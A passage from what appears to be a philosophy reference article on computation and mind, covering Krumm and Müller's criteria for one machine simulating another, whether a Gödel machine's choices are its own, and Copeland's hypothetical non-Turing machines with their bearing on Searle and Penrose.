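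Requiring the decoder to be simple doesn't solve the problem. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that simulates another machine, T, step by step but scrambles every square of T's tape not currently in use, combining each digit with a key digit that takes extremely long to compute. The simulation contains all of T's states, but no simple decoder can read them.

Krumm and Müller's last proposal is that the decoding should preserve structure, so that a small change in T's state corresponds to a small change in the machine simulating it. The counting machine fails this test, at least with the simplest measure of distance, because two states of T that differ in one digit can correspond to counts that are very far apart. But they have no general definition of a small change, and the conjecture remains unproved.

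If it is true, a programmer who wants to know what such a machine will choose has to run the machine, or something that contains a copy of it. In that sense the choice would be the machine's own. But this concerns how the machine gets from its goal to its action, not where the goal came from. A Gödel machine given the opposite utility function would be just as much the source of its rewrites. A simulated storm might also be the source of its own path, even though it has no goals. And if a choice is only someone's own when they also chose the goals behind it, many human choices would fail too, because they serve inborn drives.

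### Machines that are not Turing machines

Many arguments on both sides depend on the assumption that a machine can compute only what a Turing machine can. Copeland points out that Turing never claimed this, since his thesis was only about what people can calculate by following rules. In 1939 Turing described machines with an added "oracle", which could be a device that determines whether any given program halts.

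Copeland also imagines a machine that receives two electric charges, each representing a number, and prints 1 if they are exactly equal and 0 otherwise. No Turing machine can do this for all computable numbers. For example, one number could be 0, and the nth digit of the other could be 1 if the nth even number above 2 is an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and 0 otherwise. A program can compute as many of these digits as we like, but checking them one by one will never show that the two numbers are equal. Copeland's machine would settle the conjecture in one step.

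Copeland's machine would need charges of exactly the right size, but real charge comes in whole electrons and real circuits are noisy. Copeland offers the machine only to illustrate what is possible in principle. He thinks it is an open question whether nature contains any such process, though nothing in known physics suggests that it does.

If brains did contain such a process, Searle's argument would not apply to them, because it requires a man who can carry out every step of the program by hand, and nobody can compare two charges exactly with pencil and paper. Such a brain could also be a computing machine in Copeland's sense even if, as Penrose concludes, no program can imitate it.
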